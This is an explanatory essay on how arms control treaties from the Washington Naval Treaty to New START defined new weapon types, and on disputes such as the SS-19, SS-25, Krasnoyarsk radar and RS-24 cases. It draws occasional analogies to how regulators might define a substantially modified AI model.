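George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet...*, 1991) on July 31, 1991. The treaty worked mainly by capping totals. Each side could have up to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 6,000 warheads as counted by the treaty's rules, and 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight on its deployed missiles. Within those limits, each side could introduce new types of missile freely, with some exceptions, such as a ban on new heavy ICBMs.

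The treaty still needed a definition because its rules for counting warheads differed for new and existing types. Suppose it assigned three warheads to an existing missile and the owner wanted to deploy the missile with six. The owner could not raise the number for an existing type. But if a modified version qualified as a new type, its number would depend on its own flight tests, so the owner could test and deploy it with six. All six would count toward the limit of 6,000 warheads.

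SALT II's ban on new types gave a country a reason to describe a new missile as an upgrade, as the United States accused the Soviet Union of doing with the SS-25. START I created the opposite incentive, because a country could gain by describing an upgrade as a new missile. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the definition was meant to prevent this by requiring significant engineering and flight-testing before a missile could qualify as new.

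The full definition is in the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to START I. A new type had to differ from every type declared earlier in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant in any stage;
- the launch-weight, by 10% or more;
- the length of the first stage, or of the assembled missile without its front section, by 10% or more;
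- the diameter of the first stage, by 5% or more;
- the throw-weight, by an increase of 21% or more, together with a change of 5% or more in the length of the first stage.

The measurement excluded the front section, the part at the top that contains the reentry vehicles, so a longer front section did not make a new missile. SALT II still allowed a difference of exactly 5%, but under START I a difference of exactly 10% in launch-weight was enough for a new type.

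A missile could differ from each earlier type in a different way. It might have more stages than one earlier type, a different propellant from another and a wider first stage than a third. But if a country relied on throw-weight to show that a missile was new, it had to compare both throw-weight and first-stage length with the same earlier missile. Otherwise it could have claimed large changes in both by comparing throw-weight with a missile that had a low one and length with a different missile that was short.

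Moving a missile from a silo to a submarine did not make it a new type, and the limits for silo-based and submarine-based missiles both applied to it. An AI rule could treat a model the same way when a developer puts it into a different product without retraining it.

### Why throw-weight was tied to length

Throw-weight was the last issue to be settled. In July 1991, after four days of talks, US Secretary of State James Baker announced that only one disagreement remained. The Los Angeles Times article *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports* described it as a highly technical dispute over the definition of throw-weight. The definition mattered because throw-weight helps determine how many warheads a missile can carry.

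Bush and Gorbachev settled START I's definition of a new type of missile over lunch in London. According to an account in *Engineer Memoirs*, the Soviet side agreed to make throw-weight one of the criteria, but a missile's throw-weight could rise by as much as 21% before the missile counted as a new type. The account presents this as a concession with a generous allowance for upgrades. The high threshold made it hard to claim new status for a minor upgrade, but it also left more room to improve an existing missile.

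An increase in throw-weight alone did not make a missile new under the treaty, probably because throw-weight measures what a missile can do, which can change without a new design. The same missile can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance, for instance, so a new flight test could show a higher throw-weight with almost the same hardware.

The length of the first stage is a physical feature, defined as the length of the rocket motor for a solid-fuel missile and the combined length of the propellant tanks for a liquid-fuel one. Changing it by 5% takes real engineering work, and an inspector can check the change with a measuring tape. Requiring both changes ensured that a new type performed much better and had a different body.

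Because the test combined throw-weight with first-stage length, a country could greatly increase a missile's throw-weight and still have it count as an existing type, as long as the first stage stayed the same length. The limit of 3,600 metric tons on total throw-weight offered some protection against such increases, because it applied to both existing and new types.

The negotiators also had to specify how to measure throw-weight. The US State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol*, another part of START I, set a standard distance of 11,000 kilometers for a new ICBM and 9,500 kilometers for a new SLBM. In at least one flight test, the missile had to demonstrate the maximum throw-weight that calculations showed it could deliver over that distance. This prevented a country from making a missile look weaker by testing it only with light loads. Tests of AI models also need standard conditions,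 such as a set amount of inference compute.

### New START drew the line at what inspectors could measure

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, a few months after START I expired. It entered into force on February 5, 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers, 1,550 warheads, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The warhead limit was 74% lower than START I's, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

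New START used a shorter definition that dropped launch-weight and throw-weight. A missile was a new type if it differed from every earlier type in the number of stages or the type of propellant, or by more than 3% in the length of the first stage, the diameter of the first stage, or the length of the missile without its front section.

The 3% threshold came from the limits of measurement. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that inspectors accepted a missile as the declared type if their measurements were within 3% of the declared dimensions. A smaller threshold would have been unworkable, because an ordinary measuring error could have made an old missile count as a new one. An AI rule would have the same problem if it counted a model as new when its score changed by 2 points on a benchmark where the same model's score varies by 3 points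 between runs.

Such a sensitive test was acceptable partly because classifying a missile as a new type had few consequences. New START allowed new types within its overall limits. It also replaced the fixed number of warheads assigned to every missile of a type with a count of the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile. A country therefore had less to gain from disputing whether a modified missile was new.

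The definition of a new type applied only to ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers. New START had a separate category for other weapons, called new kinds of strategic offensive arms. If either side believed the other was developing one, it could raise the matter in a joint commission. The country developing the weapon had to try to resolve the disagreement there, but it did not have to delay deployment in the meantime. The United States stated during the negotiations that it would not regard future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as new kinds if they fell outside the treaty's existing definitions.

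The United States and Russia extended New START by five years in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor. This ended its definition of a new type, its limits on warheads and launchers, and the duty to declare new missiles. Each country was then free under arms control law to decide for itself what to call a modified missile.

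### One missile under three definitions

Suppose a country has a light, solid-fuel ICBM with three stages, which it first tested before May 1979. Its engineers make the missile slightly wider and 4% longer, measured with or without the front section. The new version can carry a heavier load and resembles no existing missile except the original.

| Feature | Existing missile | Modified missile | Change | SALT II | START I | New START |
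|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3 | 3 | None | Same | Same | Same |
| Propellant | Solid | Solid | None | Same | Same | Same |
| Missile length | 18.00 m | 18.72 m | 4% | Within limit | Within limit | **New type** |
| First-stage length | 8.00 m | 8.48 m | 6% | Not compared | Within limit | **New type** |
| First-stage diameter, also the largest | 2.00 m | 2.08 m | 4% | Within limit | Within limit | **New type** |
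| Launch-weight | 50,000 kg | 54,000 kg | 8% | **New type** | Within limit | Not compared |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | 20% | **New type** | Within limit | Not compared |

SALT II would have treated the modified missile as new because of both its launch-weight and its throw-weight. The country could have deployed it legally only by using its single allowance for a new light ICBM.

Under START I, the same missile would have been an upgrade of an existing type. The country could have deployed it but not increased the number of warheads assigned to it. Under New START, it would have been a new type because of its dimensions, and the country could have deployed it within the overall limits.

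Under START I, the missile would have counted as new if the engineers had raised its throw-weight by 22% instead of 20%, because its first stage was already 6% longer. If they had lengthened the first stage by only 4%, the missile would not have counted as new even with a 60% increase in throw-weight, as long as its other features stayed within their limits.

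## What happened when a new weapon was called an upgrade?

Under these treaties, each country classified its own weapons. When the Soviet Union declared a missile to be a modernized version of an old one, the United States could accept this or object, but no court could settle the dispute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union benefited from classifying a large missile as light, and in the 1980s from classifying a disputed missile as old. By 2007 different rules applied, and Russia benefited from classifying an upgraded missile as new.

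### How the two governments handled complaints

The SALT I accords created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where American and Soviet officials met to discuss how each country was carrying out the agreements. The SCC did not collect evidence or issue rulings. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each government watched the other with its own satellites and sensors and decided for itself whether the other was complying. A government could use the SCC to ask for an explanation or negotiate a remedy. If that failed, it could turn to political leaders or, in an extreme case, withdraw from the treaty.

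This worked well for practical problems. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union could add missile launchers on submarines beyond a certain number only if it dismantled older launchers. By 1976 it had fallen behind, and Soviet officials admitted in the SCC, before the United States had complained, that they were late in dismantling 41 launchers. They expected to finish by June 1 and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviet Union had met both conditions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank.

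The United States had also noticed about 150 silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. SALT I prohibited new ICBM launchers, but the Soviet Union said the silos were launch control centers. The United States closed the discussion in early 1977, after its intelligence supported this explanation. The Heritage Foundation study still raised the concern that the silos could hold missiles later.

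In both cases the two governments agreed on what the rule meant, and American intelligence could check the facts. Larger disputes arose when one of these conditions was missing.

### The SS-19 and the meaning of "heavy"

The SALT I Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from putting much larger missiles into its existing silos. But the agreement did not define how large a heavy missile was.

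American negotiators had proposed a limit on missile volume. Their Soviet counterparts replied that a definition of a heavy missile was unnecessary because both sides "knew what was meant", according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979). On the day of the signing, the United States unilaterally stated that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". The largest light ICBM at the time was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of about 69 cubic meters.

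In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19. The 1978 study gives the SS-19's volume as about 100 cubic meters, 45% more than the SS-11's, while the 1979 paper gives the difference as more than 60%. The limit the United States had in mind was 70 cubic meters in one account and 79 in the other. The SS-19 was heavy by the American standard on any of these figures.

American critics felt misled. Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, had assured members of Congress in 1972 that the agreement prohibited converting light missiles to heavy ones and that limits on silo size would make the ban verifiable. The Soviet Union could answer that it had never accepted the American definition and had kept to the rule it did accept. American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos by more than the permitted 10 to 15 percent.

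The State Department concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The legal argument is strong, since one party cannot bind another by announcing how it reads a text. Even Colin Gray, a defense analyst whom the 1978 study cites as a critic of the silo rule, wrote that the Soviet Union was violating only "a unilateral American understanding" of what counted as a light missile.

The agreement had still failed to do what the United States wanted. According to the Pentagon history *SALT II*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's department feared that the SS-18 and SS-19, with their high throw-weight and better guidance, would threaten American land-based missiles. But in 1972, just before the SALT II talks began, the US Air Force had thought others were greatly exaggerating the danger to its missiles.

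The definition was probably left out on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argues that the Soviet Union resisted a strict definition because it wanted to deploy the SS-19 as a light missile. The federation, which supported arms control, also faulted the United States for relying on loose provisions and informal understandings.

SALT II finally defined light missiles, but it set the upper limit at the SS-19, which the United States had considered too large. The same could happen with an AI law that leaves "substantial modification" undefined. By the time a regulator defines the term, developers may have released several large upgrades, and the regulator may find it easier to accept them as the baseline than to order them withdrawn.

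### The SS-25 and a baseline from the 1960s

SALT II was much more precise, with its 5% limits and its allowance of one new light ICBM for each country. In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, and declared it as its one new type. On February 8, 1983, it tested a second missile, which the United States called the SS-25, that was small, had a single warhead and could travel on a truck.

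The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13, which it had first tested in 1965. Only 60 SS-13s entered service because of problems with the guidance system and motor. Both missiles had three stages and used solid fuel, so the dispute was over the percentage differences between them. Timbie (1985), a State Department official, explained in a memo to his superiors, *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, that the American objection was based on throw-weight.

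The United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight, because American surveillance had been less effective in the 1960s. The Soviet Union published neither missile's specifications and encrypted much of the data the SS-25 transmitted during tests. In the SCC, Soviet officials said the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight because their payload data was inaccurate.

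By 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered that the United States had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The United States rejected his technical arguments.

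To see how large the errors would have had to be, suppose the American estimate was 100 units for the SS-13 and therefore 150 for the SS-25.

| | American estimate | If both missiles really had 125 units | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-13 | 100 | 125 | 20% too low |
| SS-25 | 150 | 125 | 20% too high |
| Difference between the missiles | 50% | None | |

Errors of 20% in opposite directions in the two missiles' throw-weight estimates would have accounted for the entire difference. If the estimate for the SS-25 was correct, the SS-13 would have needed a throw-weight of at least 143 units for the SS-25 to stay within the 5% limit, and the American estimate for the SS-13 would have been 30% too low. These errors are large, but no one could rule them out from the published evidence.

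The SS-25 had a bus, the mechanism that aims and releases reentry vehicles, but the SS-13 did not. Throw-weight includes the bus, so a comparison of the two missiles may have depended partly on which parts of the SS-13 an analyst counted.

The United States had a second charge, which applied if the SS-25 counted as an existing type of missile and so did not break the limit of one new type. For an existing type with one warhead and a bus, SALT II required the reentry vehicle to make up at least half the throw-weight, to stop a country from leaving room for extra warheads. American intelligence estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up only 40 to 50 percent, which would have broken this rule. Soviet officials replied that the real reentry vehicle weighed more than half the throw-weight, and implied that they had tested the missile with a lighter instrument package in its place.

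The Federation of American Scientists thought this charge mattered little even if true, because it doubted that the missile could carry even one extra warhead. If one reentry vehicle took up 40% of the throw-weight, two would take up 80%. That would leave only 20% for the bus, its guidance and its propellant, which together normally took about half.

**American officials became more certain of a violation over time.** In March 1983 President Reagan said that hard evidence of a treaty violation was difficult to establish. In January 1984 his administration called the SS-25 a probable violation of the limit on new types. By February 1985 it had "convincing evidence" from two years of tests, according to the White House's declassified *National Security Decision Directive Number 161* (1985). In October Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the missile "an unquestionable violation", the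 Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*.

The Soviet government said in June 1985 that the United States had made up the charge of a new Soviet missile to justify building its own, the Midgetman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Like the Soviet missile, Midgetman was a small missile with one warhead. It would have been the second new American type, after the MX. American officials replied that Midgetman was still far from its first flight test and so broke no rule.

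In 1984, the Federation of American Scientists considered the violation unproven, but it did not think the Soviet Union had acted innocently. It thought a missile tested in 1983 was likely to differ significantly from one designed in the 1960s, and it suspected that Soviet negotiators had planned to use the SS-13 as a loophole. Two more years of tests probably improved the American estimate for the SS-25, but they could improve the SS-13 estimate much less, and that was the weaker of the two.

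SALT II could have prevented the dispute by listing which old missiles each country was allowed to modernize. Without a list, the Soviet Union could name whichever old missile suited it as the new one's predecessor. An AI developer with several approved models could do the same by comparing an upgrade with whichever one makes the change look smallest. Unlike the treaty negotiators, a regulator that keeps a copy of the approved model can test it again years later.

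### Reagan's decision to abandon the SALT limits

On May 27, 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the limits in the SALT I Interim Agreement and SALT II. In June 1985, he had offered the Soviet Union more time to correct its conduct, but his administration had found no progress since then. The White House's declassified *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives the "continuing pattern" of Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason. It calls the limit of one new type a central provision of SALT II and accuses the Soviet Union of adding illegal missiles to its forces.

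The SS-25 was important to the decision but does not fully explain it. Reagan also objected to the encryption of test data, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, the growth of Soviet forces and the slow pace of new negotiations. SALT II was already weak because it had never been ratified and its planned term had ended. The administration's 1985 directive described the SS-25 as a breach of a political commitment rather than a legal obligation.

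Supporters of the treaty thought abandoning its limits would do more harm than the violation. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that SALT II restrained active Soviet production lines, which could produce missiles faster than American lines could. Reagan believed the limits restrained little. In a letter to Congress published by the American Presidency Project, he wrote that Soviet ballistic missile warheads had risen from about 5,000 to more than 9,000 since 1979. He also thought the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand its forces much beyond existing plans if SALT II ended.

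The SCC held a special session on the decision in July 1986 at the Soviet Union's request. The United States offered to deploy no more missiles and bombers, and no more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat did not change significantly. The Soviet Union responded negatively. On November 28 the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying its 131st bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

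### When is a rebuilt radar a new one?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles. It also restricted large radars, because a country could use them to guide interceptors. Each country had to place future early-warning radars "along the periphery of its national territory" and face them outward. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt.

In the early 1980s the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The site was about 750 kilometers from the Mongolian border, and the radar appeared to face northeast across Siberia toward the Pacific. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and also proposed a definition of the country's periphery that would have included the site.

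Observers disagreed about the radar's purpose. The White House saw it as one of several signs that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defense. The Federation of American Scientists thought the radar would more likely help weapons attack satellites. Drawing on later evidence, Podvig and Woolf conclude that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union chose its location for convenience. In their view, it was unsuitable for directing a missile defense, so the violation was clear but its military importance was doubtful.

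The Soviet Union had its own complaint about American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States had operated early-warning stations at both sites since the 1960s and was now installing large modern radars there. The treaty required early-warning radars deployed in the future to be on the edge of a country's own territory, and neither site was. The American case therefore depended on treating the work as modernization of existing stations. The Soviet Union argued that the United States was building new radars.

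The treaty had no percentages like SALT II's to settle this. Each station kept its location and purpose, but its main equipment changed. Whether the United States was upgrading old radars or building new ones depends on whether a radar is defined by its site and job or by its equipment. The same question arises when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot but keeps the chatbot's name and function.

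Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. In a reply to them, *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, the Russian scholar Stefanovich (2020) argues that the complaint deserves more attention than they gave it. The Soviet Union never managed to offset the American complaint with its own.

The United States raised Krasnoyarsk in the SCC in 1983, and the two governments argued about it for six years. Three members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 largely agreed that the radar was unsuitable for missile defense, but found that its location and direction conflicted with the treaty. They also questioned its value for tracking objects in space, a point Soviet representatives had to concede in the SCC. The Soviet Union offered to stop construction or reorient the radar, but the United States insisted that it be dismantled. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in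 a letter to President Bush in September 1989.

Gorbachev's reasons went well beyond the radar. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, American diplomats had told the Soviet government that new agreements on strategic weapons would be impossible unless it corrected the violation. Stefanovich adds that the Soviet Union wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. An American withdrawal would have cleared the way for Reagan's planned missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The accusation had also helped Reagan answer opponents of that program.

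The SCC contributed to the outcome by giving both governments a shared understanding of where the radar stood, which way it faced and what the complaint was. But only political leaders could decide that the radar was worth giving up. With the SS-25, the SCC could not even establish the facts, because the two sides disagreed about the throw-weight of both missiles and the Soviet Union would not disclose their specifications. The SCC also could not resolve the argument about Thule and Fylingdales by interpreting the treaty, because both governments had to agree to any interpretation.

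### The RS-24: an upgrade that Russia called new

Under START I, a country that wanted to put more warheads on a missile had a reason to call the missile new. Russia was in this position in the 2000s. Its old multiple-warhead missiles were reaching the end of their service lives, and the Topol-M, the only ICBM in production, was replacing them but carried one warhead. Podvig and Woolf write that the only practical way to avoid a steep fall in the number of warheads was to put several on the Topol-M.

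Russia first tested such a missile on May 29, 2007, and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A second test followed in December, apparently with three warheads. Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2007), described the RS-24 as a Topol-M with multiple warheads. It noted that START I prohibited this upgrade but appeared to allow Russia to list the result as a new missile.

The dispute again depended on the baseline. According to a July 2007 article from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Russia might be able to justify the label if the RS-24 was compared with the older Topol (the SS-25 in U.S. terminology), but the missile was most likely already a violation if compared with the Topol-M, because the two apparently had the same weight and dimensions. A higher throw-weight would not have helped without a change in the length of the first stage. START I compared a new type with every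 earlier one, so the comparison with the Topol-M was hard to avoid.

The United States chose not to challenge the declaration. Officials from both countries worked out the details in START I's commission, which filled the SCC's role for this treaty. Their agreement appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007). To convert a Topol-M test launcher for the RS-24, Russia replaced some cables and boxes of equipment, then marked the launcher with paint or something similar so that inspectors could identify it. The canister that held the missile had a removable section painted red and a four-digit number on its side.

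START I normally required differences related to how a missile worked, so that inspectors could tell a new type from an old one. The RS-24 had none, and the commission accepted the red section and the number instead. These markings helped inspectors keep count but did not show that Russia had designed a new missile. Podvig and Woolf conclude that by all indications both governments knew the RS-24 could be considered a violation. They see the arrangement as an example of how flexible a strict treaty can be when both sides want to avoid a dispute.

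This flexibility weakened the rule that START I's negotiators had written to prevent this kind of relabeling. A regulator and an AI developer could reach a similar understanding if each newly approved model got a fresh baseline for measuring improvement. A developer whose model had used up its permitted improvement could call the next version new, and a regulator that wanted to preserve good relations might accept a new name and some paperwork as enough.

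Podvig and Woolf suggest that the violation might have been militarily significant, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. By 2024 Russia had 204 launchers for the RS-24, with about four warheads per missile, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2024* (2024). That comes to 816 warheads, compared with 204 if each missile carried only one. But the first RS-24s entered service in 2010, after START I had expired. While the treaty was in force, the label let Russia flight-test the missile, so that it was ready for deployment soon after the restriction ended. The Bulletin's table still lists the RS-24's Western name as SS-27 Mod 2, meaning a second version of the Topol-M.

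## What happened when treaties limited one part and states improved another?

A state can also get around a limit without mislabeling anything by improving a feature the rule doesn't cover. Navies did this with old battleships in the 1920s, and missile designers did it with warheads in the 1970s. More recently, the United States has kept its old nuclear explosives and put new fuzes and tails on them.

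### The Washington Naval Treaty and the angle of the guns

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race in building battleships. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, with a few exceptions, banned the construction of new ones until November 1931.

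The navies therefore had to keep many ships that they had designed around 1910, before aircraft and submarines were a serious threat. According to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, Britain and the United States were anxious to protect their older ships against both, so the treaty allowed some rebuilding. The clause appears in the official British edition, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), and set these conditions:

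- A country could rebuild a capital ship only to defend it against attack from the air or by submarines.
- For that purpose it could thicken the decks or add bulges, which are compartments along the hull that absorb the explosion of a torpedo.
- The additions could not increase the ship's displacement by more than 3,000 tons.
- The side armor had to stay the same, and so did the caliber, number and "general type of mounting" of the main guns.

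France and Italy could also fit thicker armor and larger guns, up to 16 inches. In the American fleet, 3,000 tons was 9% to 14% of a ship's existing displacement.

The clause did not mention how far a gun could tilt upward. A steeper angle sends a shell farther, and long range had become more useful because aircraft could now report where the shells landed. Thirteen of the 18 American battleships could raise their main guns to only 15 degrees, according to the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs' *Increase in Limit of Cost of Naval Vessels* (1927), which gave them a maximum range of 21,000 to 24,000 yards. The five newest could raise theirs to 30 degrees and fire about 35,000 yards.

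The Navy wanted to alter the older ships. It expected the work to increase the gun range of two of them, the *Oklahoma* and the *Nevada*, by at least 40%, to about 34,000 yards. The work would cost $470,000 per ship, about 7% of the cost of a full modernization, and would not add guns or change their caliber.

In March 1923 Congress voted $6.5 million to alter all thirteen ships, after hearing incorrectly that other navies were making similar changes. The British ambassador objected, assuring the State Department that Britain had not raised the guns of any capital ship after it entered service. The Navy Department then admitted that it had exaggerated the British advantage in range and set the money aside. Congress repealed the appropriation in April 1924.

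Britain considered the change a major alteration that the treaty prohibited. But Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, who had signed the treaty for the United States, agreed with Japan that it was minor and therefore legal, according to *The American Navy*, a news agency report from January 1925.

The text gives each side some support. The clause first prohibits any reconstruction except for defense against aircraft and submarines, and a longer-range gun doesn't help with either. But it then lists the features of the main guns that had to stay the same, and elevation is not on the list. The American reading seems slightly better, because much of that list would have been unnecessary if the opening words already banned every change to the guns.

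Britain read the clause broadly in other ways too. According to TIME's *Army & Navy*, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald told the House of Commons that a United States plan to put oil-burning boilers in six old ships would also violate the treaty.

Hughes thought raising the guns was legal but unwise. He expected other countries to do the same, which would defeat the spirit of the treaty, according to *Gun Elevations* (1923) in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion. President Coolidge went further in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference* (1925), saying the legal question was irrelevant. He thought arms limitation depended more on public support than on the treaty's wording, and that legal improvements like this one could weaken that support.

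This restraint lasted about two more years. In March 1927 Congress authorized the modernization of the *Oklahoma* and the *Nevada*, including the higher gun elevation. The committee had no doubt that the treaty allowed the change and saw it only as a question of policy. It wanted the same for the other 11 ships, so that foreign battleships could not outrange them. The Navy modernized the two ships between 1927 and 1929, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Nevada Class (BB-36 and BB-37)*. It later increased the gun elevation on the two *Pennsylvania*-class ships, but not on the *New York* and the *Texas*, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps.

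In December 1927, US Secretary of State Frank Kellogg denied that Britain had ever objected to the alteration, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Elevation of Guns* (1928). But in Hansard (1924), a British minister confirms that his government had told the United States the alteration would breach the treaty.

**The rebuilding grew as the ban went on.** Japan began in 1924 with its four *Kongo*-class battlecruisers. It strengthened their decks and underwater protection but could not replace their engines, so they became slower. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the ban on new battleships through 1936, and governments informally agreed to allow more extensive rebuilding of old ships. Japan then made major structural changes to its battleships. In June 1930 the US Navy announced plans to add about 3,000 tons to each of eight more ships, mainly for deck armor and bulges, according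 to the Evening Post's *American Navy* (1930).

Rebuilding did not make an old ship equal to a new one. Osprey Publishing questions how much protection the Japanese ships gained, because their dated designs limited what armor and bulges could do. Italy rebuilt four battleships, and the last two returned to service in 1940. Comando Supremo's *Italy and the Washington Naval Treaty* concludes that those two were not worth the cost and that the resources could have gone to destroyers or to finishing a modern battleship sooner. The limit on new ships therefore still constrained the navies, even though each improved its old ones.

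The negotiators clearly foresaw the added protection and accepted it as part of the agreement. They also scheduled a conference for eight years after the treaty took effect, to consider changes that new technology might require. Gun elevation looks more like an oversight. The negotiators had thought about the guns in enough detail to list three other features, but about a year later the signatories were arguing over elevation.

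### SALT I counted launchers and left out warheads

The SALT I Interim Agreement limited silo size but did not define a new missile. Its larger gap was that it froze the number of missile launchers without limiting the number of warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). Such a missile releases its warheads one at a time, each toward a different target.

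The United States was the first to deploy missiles with multiple warheads that could be aimed at separate targets. It began deploying the three-warhead Minuteman III in 1970, two years before the agreement, and the Poseidon submarine missile in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with the SS-17, which carried four warheads, the SS-19, which carried six, and the SS-18, which carried ten. These figures and the later totals in this table come from General Edward Rowny, who represented the American military chiefs in the SALT II talks. The launcher limits come from *SALT II*, the Pentagon history.

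| | ICBM launchers under SALT I | Warheads with one per ICBM | Warheads after both sides deployed MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1,054 | About 2,000 |
| Soviet Union | 1,618 | 1,618 | About 6,000 |

The Soviet Union almost quadrupled its ICBM warheads without breaking the limit on launchers. The middle column describes the forces before either side had MIRVs, so its US figure is slightly too low for 1972. Rowny gives no date for his totals, but his Soviet figure fits the early 1980s better than 1979, when all Soviet ballistic missiles together carried about 5,000 warheads by President Reagan's count.

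Rowny opposed SALT II, and his comparison leaves out submarines, where the United States was ahead. It had 656 submarine missiles and eventually put Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, typically with ten warheads apiece, for a total of nearly 5,000 warheads. The number of separate targets that American land and sea missiles could strike rose from about 1,700 to about 7,000.

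**MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first.** Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. Destroying all 1,054 American ICBMs would then take 2,108 warheads. With one warhead on each missile, the Soviet Union would need 2,108 missiles, more than SALT I allowed, and an attack would use up more missiles than it destroyed. With ten warheads on each missile, 211 missiles would be enough, and each could destroy five American ICBMs.

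The attacker would also have needed accurate warheads, and American officials disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union would have them. Even after a successful attack, the United States would have kept its submarines and could have retaliated. But the agreement was meant to stabilize the balance between the two countries, and the improvement it did not limit made both countries' land-based missiles more dangerous and more vulnerable.

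The negotiators knew about MIRVs. In 1970 each side had proposed a ban that the other would not accept. The American version prohibited testing and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up with American technology.

*SALT II* explains that the Soviet Union got more launchers because the United States had more warheads, more accurate missiles and working MIRVs. The United States thus gave up an advantage in launchers, which the agreement counted, and kept its advantages in features that the agreement did not count. The trade favored the United States only while the Soviet Union lacked MIRVs, because the larger Soviet missiles could eventually carry more warheads.

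In the autumn of 1972, before the SALT II talks opened, American officials were already discussing a ban or limit on MIRVs. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. By 1979 both countries had hundreds of MIRV missiles, and SALT II only capped them. The two governments did not agree to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles until START II, in 1993, and that treaty never entered into force.

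### New fuzes and tails for old warheads

In April 2010 the Obama administration ruled out new warheads and "new military missions or new capabilities for nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*. No treaty required this promise, and it did not specify how to measure a new capability or which earlier version of a weapon to use as the baseline.

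The United States was also extending the lives of its warheads by replacing aging parts while keeping their nuclear designs. One was the W76, the most numerous American warhead, which submarines carry on Trident II missiles. The program was meant to extend its life from 20 to 60 years, according to The National Interest's *The "Super-Fuze"*. It also gave the W76 a new fuze, the device that determines when the warhead explodes.

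The old fuze set off the explosion at a fixed height. A warhead on a slightly long path could pass over its target and explode too far beyond it. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, describe how the new fuze corrects for this:

1. The missile aims slightly beyond the target.
2. While the warhead is still 60 to 80 kilometers up, the fuze measures its altitude.
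3. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will land too far away, and if it is lower, it will land short.
4. The fuze adjusts the height of the explosion so that more warheads explode close enough above the target to destroy it.

The new fuze doesn't make the missile more accurate, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it raises a warhead's chance of destroying a very strongly protected Russian silo from about 50% to 86%. Matching that with the old fuze would take three warheads, because the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. They therefore say that the fuze triples the force's killing power, although each warhead's chance of success rises by a factor of about 1.7.

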